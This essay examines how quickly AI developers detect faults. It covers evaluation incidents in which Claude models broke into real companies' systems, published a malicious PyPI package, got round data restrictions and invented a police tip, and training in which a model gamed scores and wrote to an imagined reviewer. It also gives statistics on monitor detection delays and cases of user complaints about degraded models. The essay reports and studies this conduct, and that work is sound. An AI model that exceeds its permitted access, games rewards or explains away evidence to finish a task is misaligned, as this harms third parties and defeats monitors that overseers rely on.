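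Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks.

The 90-minute response time is good, but it is measured from the arrival of the tip, so we can learn little from it about detection. If "several weeks" means three, the access was open for about 504 hours before the tip, and the response took 0.3% of the total time. Nothing published so far shows how much longer the misuse would have continued without the tip.

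### Test runs that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in happened that month, so OpenAI took at most 20 days to detect it. The two critical OpenAI incidents disclosed in October took months to surface.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Within hours, the company found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, 24 July, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a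 model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

In four runs of one test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

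The victims were poorly placed to report the problem. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the harmful package after about an hour, by far the fastest detection in the episode. But evidently nobody traced the package to Anthropic as a result, and Anthropic had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident.

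### Whether Anthropic would have noticed unaided

Anthropic called its search "proactive", which was true in the sense that no victim had complained, but it also credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the search. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic argues that its models are probably not seriously misaligned, partly because its monitoring would have shown it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi responds to that argument by asking, "So, are you sure you would notice?", and points to the 141,006 runs.

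The dates support the critics. The earliest of the three break-ins had been in Anthropic's records for 85 to 114 days, and the company found it about a day after it started looking. The search was quick partly because OpenAI had given Anthropic something specific to look for. Until then, Anthropic had assumed that the test machines couldn't reach the open internet, so it had little reason to check whether they had.

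The privacy controls that Anthropic cited as an obstacle in 2025 did not explain this delay, because these transcripts showed only a model working on a test.

Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations suffered from a lack of attention as much as a lack of tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, the same month as the earliest of the three break-ins. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the company expanded monitoring of the AI agents its staff used. Anthropic admits that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran an automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

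A sample easily misses faults this rare. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 5% sample, about 7,000 runs, would include at least one of the six only 26% of the time, and a 25% sample 82% of the time. If the automated reviewer then recognised only half of the bad runs it read, the 25% sample would catch at least one about 55% of the time. People cannot read enough runs to make up for this. According to thezvi, Anthropic's researchers examine about 50 cases a week from the monitoring of internal agents, and at that rate 141,006 runs would take 54 years.

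Anthropic's staff noticed faults sooner where they were watching closely. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, they saw the model writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and finding ways to score well without doing the task. They threw away three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet learned the habit. No customer could have reported that fault either. A habit that appears across thousands of training tasks is easier to spot than six odd runs, but staff had also built monitoring for this kind of cheating, because they had not noticed it in an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training.

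Automatic monitoring still depends on people acting on its alarms. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms about flawed training tasks, and those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The break-in that the first search missed

The July search missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. One of the tests contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in an assessment of how the models had behaved.

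In that assessment, Anthropic blames the omission on the "agentic" search it used to disclose quickly, in which an AI model looks for relevant transcripts instead of checking every one. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. The records had not changed between July and August, and the break-in surfaced because an outside investigator needed a complete set.

Anthropic ran a much wider scan only after that, covering about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

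That result is reassuring, and re-finding known incidents is a fair way to test a scan. But with only four known incidents, the test is less conclusive than the size of the scan suggests. A scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

The Mythos 5 break-in shows how a model's own text can mislead a reviewer. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic ran the transcript through new monitors that read such reasoning after the fact, and they missed the incident because they accepted the model's explanation. They caught the other two incidents that Anthropic had examined in depth. The company's new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but the company built them after it knew what had happened.

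Anthropic's staff had at first accepted much the same explanation. On 30 July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, reasoning that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not much change Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. By 31 August Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to the models, which had explained away inconvenient evidence and taken harmful actions to finish a task. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

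Anthropic knew by 24 July that its models had attacked real companies, but it took up to 38 more days to judge publicly that the models' behaviour was seriously at fault. The recorded lag therefore depends on whether the incident is dated by the break-ins or by the misaligned behaviour, and either choice is defensible.

One test incident came to light through the UK's AI Security Institute rather than Anthropic. On 4 August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own security tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose and held the records.

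### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 on the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The model had invented the sighting, and Anthropic later pointed out that the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which does not identify the sender as an AI system.

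Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, but no customer was involved when Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police had the tip in their records from the first night. But the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This may have saved detectives from wasting time on the false tip, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone outside Anthropic to question it.

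Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the company told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip and 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

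Those nine days are easier to criticise than their share of the total suggests. By then Anthropic knew it had sent a police force false information about a real killing, and a phone call would have been enough to warn the force. The company may have used the time to look for similar cases, since its report covers several and it notified every government agency involved.

No outside complaint or tip appears in the published accounts of this discovery. Anthropic had spent August and September widening its review of test records, so the July incidents probably led to the find, though the company may have been checking these logs for some other reason.

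The tip also shows how much a search's results depend on what it looks for. Anthropic published the results of its 481-million-transcript scan 19 days before it found the tip. Those results are consistent with the tip because the scan looked for improper internet access and reported only cases as serious as the break-ins, while Claude was supposed to be on the live web when it wrote to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the behaviour it covers as significantly less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact.

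The same report describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting round restrictions on paid or protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave few details. It briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

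## How to calculate the shortest time in which a monitor can notice

Even a monitor that runs from the first minute of a fault needs time to detect it. Users complain about some answers when nothing is wrong, and the number of complaints varies by chance, so the monitor has to collect enough evidence to tell a fault from chance variation. School mathematics is enough to estimate how long that takes. The estimate depends on the share of answers affected, how much worse those answers are, how much the measure normally varies, and how many false alarms the developer will accept.

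### How a small share hides a fault

Suppose users normally complain about a fraction p₀ of the answers they rate, and a fault raises this to p₁ on the requests it touches. If the fault touches a share f of all requests, the complaint rate for the whole service becomes

(1 − f)p₀ + f·p₁ = p₀ + f(p₁ − p₀)

so it moves by only f(p₁ − p₀). As an illustration, let complaints double from 2% to 4% on affected requests, and let f be 0.8% or 16%, the shares at which Claude's routing bug started and peaked in August 2025. The overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.016% in the first case and to 2.32% in the second.

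A measured complaint rate also differs from the true rate p by chance. Over n independent ratings, the typical difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Detecting a shift half as large requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many ratings. In general, the number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

To get an actual number, the developer has to choose two risks. Let the monitor compare n ratings from before a change with n from after it, looking only for a rise, and let the risk of a false alarm be 0.1%. Chance errors follow a bell curve, which puts the alarm line 3.09 standard errors above zero. To catch a real fault 90% of the time, the true shift must lie another 1.28 standard errors above that line, or 4.37 in all. The squared errors of the two groups add up, so

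n = 4.37² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p₀)²

where p′ is the overall complaint rate during the fault. At an affected share of 16% this is 19.1 × 0.0423 / 0.0032², or about 79,000 rated requests in each group. At 0.8% it is about 29 million.

The developer's tolerance for false alarms matters much less than the affected share. Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm instead of 0.1% would cut the 29 million to about 13 million, while doubling the affected share would cut it to about 7 million.

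Users rate very few answers, so these numbers mean long waits. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that Google's engineers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant. A hypothetical service with that rate and 10 million requests a day would collect 60,000 ratings a day. With the earlier ratings already on file, it would need 1.3 days to detect the fault at 16% and 490 days at 0.8%.

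### Comparing servers and versions separately

If the fault is limited to particular servers, the developer can compare their complaint rate with the rate on the other servers. The difference is the full two percentage points, so each group needs only about 2,800 ratings, whatever the affected share. With a smaller share, the ratings from the faulty servers arrive more slowly.

| Affected share | All ratings pooled | Faulty servers compared with the rest |
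| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 29 million ratings, 490 days | 2,800 ratings, 5.8 days |
| 16% | 79,000 ratings, 1.3 days | 2,800 ratings, 7 hours |

In the invented service, separating the servers makes detection about 85 times faster at 0.8% and four to five times faster at 16%. People who run A/B tests have a similar rule. According to *Zero to Hero* (2021), analysing only the users whom a change could reach divides the variance by roughly the inverse of their share, or about 20 if they make up 5%. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) notes that those users also tend to be more alike than the general population, which lowers the noise further.

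The developer usually doesn't know in advance which servers are faulty and has to check them all. With 50 groups of servers, a 0.1% risk of a false alarm for each group would give an overall risk of nearly 5%. To bring the total back to 0.1%, the developer must set the alarm line for each group at 4.11 standard errors instead of 3.09, which raises the number of ratings needed from 2,800 to about 4,200. The extra 1,400 or so are few compared with the millions of ratings saved. The groups must also receive similar requests, which is harder to ensure. Servers set aside for very long documents may draw more complaints because long documents are difficult, and a developer who ignored this would raise an alarm about healthy servers.

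The same calculation applies to a small release. If 1% of the invented service's users get a new version, it receives 600 ratings a day. A fault that doubles complaints about all of the new version's answers would be detectable in about five days. A fault that doubles complaints about only 16% of those answers would take about 130 days to detect, and few developers delay a full release that long.

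### Watching continuously

These calculations assume a single test on a fixed number of ratings, but a monitor has to keep testing. A developer who tested each day's ratings with a 0.1% risk of a false alarm would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Netflix had this problem when it tried new software on a few users before a wider release. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes its solution, a test whose results engineers can check at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above the chosen level.

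The classic method for an endless stream of data comes from factory quality control. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 under the name cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running score W, which starts at zero, and updates it with every rating:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + z), where z = ln(probability of this rating with the fault / probability without it)

CUSUM raises the alarm when its score, W, passes a threshold h. The software has to store only the current score (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*), so a developer can run a separate CUSUM for every group of servers using little memory.

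For the faulty servers in the example, each complaint adds ln(4%/2%) = 0.69 to the score, and each rating without a complaint changes it by ln(96%/98%) = −0.021. When the servers work normally, there are on average 49 ratings without a complaint for each complaint. Together these subtract 1.01, so the score keeps falling back to zero. During the fault there are only 24, which subtract 0.49, so the score rises by about 0.2 for every 25 ratings.

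The average gain per rating during the fault is the relative entropy, D, which measures how easily the faulty ratings can be distinguished from normal ones:

D = p′·ln(p′/p₀) + (1 − p′)·ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p₀))

A score that climbs by D per rating needs about h/D ratings to reach the threshold h. For the faulty servers, D is 0.0079, so with h = 13.8 the monitor raises an alarm after about 1,700 ratings.

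The threshold also limits false alarms. When nothing is wrong, the probability ratio inside the logarithm averages exactly 1, and so does the product of any run of such ratios. Because this product is also never negative, its chance of reaching eʰ is at most 1 in eʰ. Each climb from zero therefore has at most that chance of ending in a false alarm. Wang and Xie show that the average time between false alarms is longer than eʰ ratings, which is about a million for h = 13.8.

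When the monitor pools all ratings, D falls to 0.00025 at an affected share of 16%, and the delay is about 56,000 ratings, or just under a day for the invented service. At an affected share of 0.8%, D falls to 0.00000065, and the delay is about 21 million ratings, or nearly a year.

Lorden (1971) showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* that if false alarms must be at least γ observations apart on average, then for very large γ no rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than ln γ/D, and CUSUM comes close to that limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay under the same false-alarm constraint, for any γ.

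Each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and the developer's tolerance for false alarms determines how many units the monitor must collect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the limit in these terms. It aims to detect the point in a text where a model starts making things up, and it estimates that the signals it uses supply about 3.5 units per token. A user's rating in the pooled 0.8% example supplies about five million times less, so a better source of evidence can save far more time than a better formula.

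The estimate of 21 million ratings is too high for a developer who accepts occasional false alarms. A million ratings is only the guaranteed minimum between false alarms. For a shift this small, a standard approximation that treats the score as a smooth random walk gives a true interval of more than a trillion ratings. Allowing one false alarm a year, or one every 22 million ratings, would lower the threshold to about 2.9 and the delay to about 3 million ratings. That is still 50 days, about twice as long as Claude's routing bug stayed small in August 2025. Lorden's limit does not rule out this shorter delay, because it applies only when false alarms are extremely rare.

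A monitor that averages one false alarm a year raises them at irregular intervals. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting times are roughly exponentially distributed, so each month has about an 8% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor has been quiet.

To use CUSUM, the developer also has to choose in advance what size of fault to look for, because the formula for z contains p′. If the developer tunes the pooled monitor to an affected share of 16%, the score climbs only when overall complaints exceed about 2.16%, which corresponds to a share of about 8%. If the affected share is 0.8%, the score keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm would go off only by chance. Wang and Xie describe two remedies: running several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned to a different change, or estimating the size of the change from recent data as it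 arrives.

### Scores on a fixed set of tasks

The same formula applies to evaluations. Suppose a fault lowers a model's success rate from 60% to 57%, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants to catch the drop 80% of the time. The required shift is now 2.49 standard errors, and the formula gives 2.49² × 0.485 / 0.03², or about 3,300 tasks for each version. Many evaluations are smaller than that, so a developer could easily mistake a real three-point drop for noise.

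A developer needs far fewer tasks if it runs both versions on the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a task which both versions solve, or both fail, gives no evidence about which is worse. The test therefore uses only the tasks whose result flips, and checks whether more of them flipped from success to failure than the other way. The number of tasks needed is 2.49² × (share of tasks that flip) / (drop)². If 10% flip, detecting the three-point drop takes about 690 tasks instead of 3,300.

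Some results flip even when nothing has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of the results changed, and up to 2.8% changed when they switched the chips or the serving software. Flips are therefore evidence of a fault only when there are more in one direction than the other. With about 20,000 tasks, their method found a statistically significant drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter model.

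They also found a way to use fewer tasks. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness added, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out nearly halved the test and kept more than 85% of the flips between the original model and two compressed versions. The trimmed benchmark no longer measures how good the model is overall, so a developer would need to keep the full one as well.

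Dilution also affects tests on the live service. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 60% to 40% on the requests it touches, a drop users would surely notice. If it touches 16% of requests, an unpaired evaluation that sends its tasks through the ordinary routing needs about 2,900 tasks per version. If it touches 0.8%, the evaluation needs about 1.2 million, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing bug in its early weeks. Sending a few hundred tasks to every type of server would have been a far better use of the same computing power.

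### Where the calculation breaks down

The formulas are exact about chance, but users' ratings break several of their assumptions.

The 2% complaint rate in the example is too low for real ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, found that 24% of the ratings it sampled from October 2024 and 27% of those from November were thumbs-down. If the normal rate is 25%, detecting a rise of two points on 0.8% of requests would take about 280 million ratings per group, nearly ten times as many as in the example. Detecting a doubling to 50% on the same share of requests would take only 1.8 million. The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the rise compared with the normal variation.

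The same ratings show how far a baseline can move without any known fault. With 42,857 ratings for each month, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 percentage points. The actual difference was 2.3 points, seven times the shift that a pooled monitor would have to detect at an affected share of 16%. The users, their tasks or the model may have changed between the two months. Comparing two groups of servers over the same hours, as in an A/B test, helps with this problem, whereas collecting more ratings reduces only chance errors.

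Developers can get more evidence from what users type. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the mood of each prompt that followed an answer, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. About 7% of turns were negative. If a fault doubled the negative rate on 0.8% of requests, a monitor at the invented service could in theory detect it after about 8 million turns, which is less than a day's traffic. But the overall negative rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points, and ordinary drift would hide a change that small. The labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases checked, and the first version of the classifier often mistook pasted error messages for anger.

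A second model can also grade the answers directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many labels from a model. In a simulated decline on question-answering tasks, this significantly shortened the average time to alarm, and more accurate labelling models improved the estimate further.

Automatic scores can also improve while a model gets worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes long dialogues in which models such as GPT-4o-mini became less accurate while measures of the quality of their text rose. The measures rose because the replies grew more alike and still read smoothly. A monitor that raised an alarm only when those measures fell would have missed the decline in accuracy, however many replies it processed.

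Complaints also come in clusters, but the formulas treat every rating as independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchanges with a chatbot depend on each other, because users react to earlier answers and the history shapes later ones. Survey statisticians correct for clustering by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. With ten ratings each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the required sample rises from 79,000 ratings to about 220,000.

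Sticky routing makes the clustering worse. In the earlier example, only eight of 1,000 users got the bad answers. If only one user in ten ever rates an answer, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight does, and the monitor then has no evidence.

Some faults matter even if they happen once, such as Claude's invented tip to the Philadelphia police. The normal rate of such an event is zero, so p′/p₀ is infinite and a single confirmed case is proof. The delay depends on how soon someone inspects a case. If each case has a 0.6% chance of inspection, it takes about 500 cases to reach a 95% chance that at least one has been inspected. At 6%, it takes about 50. Both figures assume that the person or program inspecting the case recognises the harm.

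## How to tell a real decline from ordinary complaints

A monitor that counts complaints needs a normal rate for comparison, which a newly released model does not have yet. Users often praise a new model for a few days and then start posting that it has got worse, whether or not anything has changed. The developer has to decide whether to look for a fault, often with little evidence beyond the posts.

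In September 2026, users who had at first found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stunning complained within days of its "lowered intelligence", according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. The article adds that such complaints follow every release to some degree. Users writing in Chinese were reportedly affected most, and many complained that OpenAI had sent their requests to a weaker model. On 15 September OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and some users said the problem had partly eased.

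The headline presents that update as the start of a repair, but the article quotes nobody at OpenAI and gives no evidence for its explanation, a shortage of computing power. The relief is also weak evidence of a repair, because people who know that an update has arrived expect better answers. The case therefore has no acknowledgement or confirmed fault that could be dated.

### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

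One reason users complain about a model that hasn't declined is that its novelty wears off. When users became convinced in mid-2023 that GPT-4 had weakened, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing flaws they had previously overlooked.

Chance alone will also disappoint some users. Suppose a model completes 75% of the tasks people give it, and each user gives it ten tasks a week. In any week, about 7.8% of users will see at least half their tasks fail. Among 100,000 users, that is about 7,800 people who might complain, even though the model is as good as before. Users who had a lucky first week will probably also see a decline afterwards.

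Users also change what they ask for. Someone who trusts a coding tool gives it longer jobs and connects more outside programs to it, and the tool then fails more often.

People also repeat complaints they have read. The OpenAI community forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* contains replies such as "Me too", along with complaints about a tool that hangs, which may be a different problem. But a popular post can also draw out people who had doubted their own observations. Several programmers who read about Claude Code's decline in April 2026 wrote that they had blamed themselves until then. A surge of agreement after such a post could be imitation or delayed reporting, and you can't tell which from its size.

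A model's score can fall on some public leaderboards even if the model hasn't changed. These leaderboards rank models by how often people prefer their answers to those of rival models. As a commenter on Hacker News explained in May 2026, an unchanged model loses more of these comparisons when stronger models join.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early attempt to measure a decline, shows how hard such results are to interpret. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers asked each model whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped showing its working. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called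 almost every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so a model that always answered "composite" would score about 50%.

These differences were much larger than chance would produce. In a second task, counting numbers with a special property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the 2023 study, a single version disagreed with itself on only 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

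Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, accepted that GPT-4 had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost ability. Their article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which developers never repeat. Later, cheaper training affects which abilities the model uses for a given prompt. For example, the coding test in the study they were reviewing failed any reply that wrapped the program in extra text, whether or not the code was correct.

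Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the prime-number test was flawed because all 500 numbers in the study's first version were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one "composite". Both were guessing, and the March version scored higher because the original test included only primes.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised study, which tested both primes and composites, still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two studies probably disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded those with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March GPT-4 could reject an even number in one step, so it did well on their list without being able to test a number that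 has no small factors.

Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the distinction between lost ability and changed behavior is little comfort to a customer whose prompts have stopped working, since a program built on the March model could break in June even if the ability remained. But the distinction affects how the developer fixes the problem. If a reworded prompt brings the good answers back, the later training is a more likely cause than damage to the model.

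### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

In late 2025 OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints that Codex was performing less well around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of this in its own use or its main product figures, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time. It published its findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) on 31 October, a week after announcing its plan.

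OpenAI moved all its staff to the version that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a product on or off. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The engineers sorted more than 100 reports a day, tested each type of hardware, and looked for links between how many users came back each hour and factors such as software version, time of day and server.

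The company found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it.
- When a conversation grows too long, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Results got worse with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions used them.
- A bug in the code that restricts the model's choice of next token made some replies switch language in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

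Changes to Codex's system prompt over the previous two months had made no difference. Customers' setups had meanwhile become more complex, with more outside tools attached, and OpenAI recommended simpler ones. The complaints therefore had some basis, but they were not evidence of one big failure. Part of the decline came from how people used Codex, which OpenAI's new features had encouraged.

The search also missed a fault that was already live. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a release of 1 October. A security measure that ran as Codex started gave the programs Codex launched different settings from those in the user's terminal, which made them fall back to other behaviour. According to Fitch, the fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in release builds on computers set up in certain ways. He reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after that release,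 and OpenAI had a fix the next day. This is Fitch's account of his own discovery, but he links to OpenAI's public records of the report and the fix.

### What turns a complaint into evidence

Fitch gave OpenAI a cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect. Few customers can find the cause themselves, but many could supply a reproducible example, a date, a version and a comparison.

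A reproducible example is a prompt, with its files and settings, that lets an engineer see the failure. One failure is not enough, because a model's answers vary. If a task fails eight times out of ten on the new version and once out of ten on the old, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about 0.3%. The date and version let engineers check which changes went out just before the trouble began. The comparison shows that the same task used to work, so the customer hasn't just moved on to harder ones.

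In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer at a pharmaceutical company reports that steps in a prepared demonstration went from two minutes to 20 after an update the day before. The post includes a date and a comparison on a fixed task, but an engineer would still need the version number and the demonstration itself.

A dated, reproducible example can be much stronger evidence of a fault than a surge in complaints. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and complaints surge after 95% of faulty releases and 70% of sound ones. A surge then raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 13%. Suppose also that customers produce a dated, reproducible example after 60% of faulty releases but only 2% of sound ones. Such an example is 30 times as likely when there is a fault, so finding one after a surge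 raises the chance from 13% to 82%.

### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

The most thorough complaint about Claude Code in spring 2026 was an audit that Stella Laurenzo of AMD posted on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how readers connected her to the account that filed it. The logs came from another programmer, Ben Vanik, who posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Vanik wrote that Claude, the model suspected of getting worse, had produced the analysis from his data.

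Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer. The audit covers 6,852 of these records from four projects between 30 January and 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited up to 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it about six times as often.

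The audit also estimates how much Claude was reasoning. Each reasoning block carries an encoded signature whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning, even when the text is hidden. By this measure, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

These comparisons use dated records, so they are much better evidence than impressions. But Vanik's own work changed in the same weeks. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then moved in early March to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. His requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. According to the audit, Claude's wasted attempts caused part of that rise, but the heavier use could itself have made Claude's work worse. The widely quoted count from Vanik's script, which caught Claude stopping early or avoiding blame, is also weak evidence. The script fired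 173 times after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to the trouble, so the earlier zero means little unless somebody also searched the older logs for the same phrases.

The table compares the audit with the changes Anthropic made. The first two changes are not among the three that Anthropic later blamed for the decline.

| Change | Date | What the audit recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
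| Model decides how long to reason | 9 February | Files read per edit fell from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next |
| Reasoning hidden from users | 5 to 12 March | Reasoning had already shortened by about two thirds |
| Default effort lowered | 4 March | Files read per edit fell from 2.5 that week to 1.7 two weeks later |
| Earlier reasoning deleted by a bug | 26 March | Interruptions nearly doubled in the audit's last nine days |
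| Length limit on replies | 16 April | Nothing, because the audit ended on 1 April |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic gave, though the company had not verified every claim. That judgment is too generous, because the length limit came 15 days after the audit ended and the deletion bug overlapped with only the audit's last week. The sharpest decline came in mid-February, before any of the three changes. In Hacker News' discussion of the audit, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*, Vanik added that he had set effort to the maximum and turned off the feature that lets the model choose how long to reason. If so, changes to those two settings don't explain his results.

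The audit was therefore right that something had gone wrong, and Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Its explanation of the cause was weaker. The audit claimed that the decline matched the hiding of Claude's reasoning "precisely", but by its own estimate the reasoning had shortened before Anthropic hid any of it. The audit also tested the popular theory that Claude reasons less during American working hours. After 8 March, the estimated reasoning was longer during those hours (589 characters) than outside them (485).

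Some heavy users in the same discussion had noticed no decline. Several of them broke their work into small, supervised steps, while Vanik let agents run alone for half an hour or more. Another commenter found that he now swore at Claude about twice as often per message, and wrote, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has."

### The cost of each mistake

A developer that believes complaints too readily wastes its engineers' time on false alarms. The Codex team re-examined more than 100 code changes in one component alone and found only a harmless difference in formatting. The developer may also withdraw a good change. For example, restoring Claude Code's higher effort risked bringing back the complaints about long waits.

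When a developer doubts real complaints for too long, customers lose work and trust in the developer. Fortune reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Vanik gave up running many agents at once. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who warned that in automated pipelines, where nobody watches each step, a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

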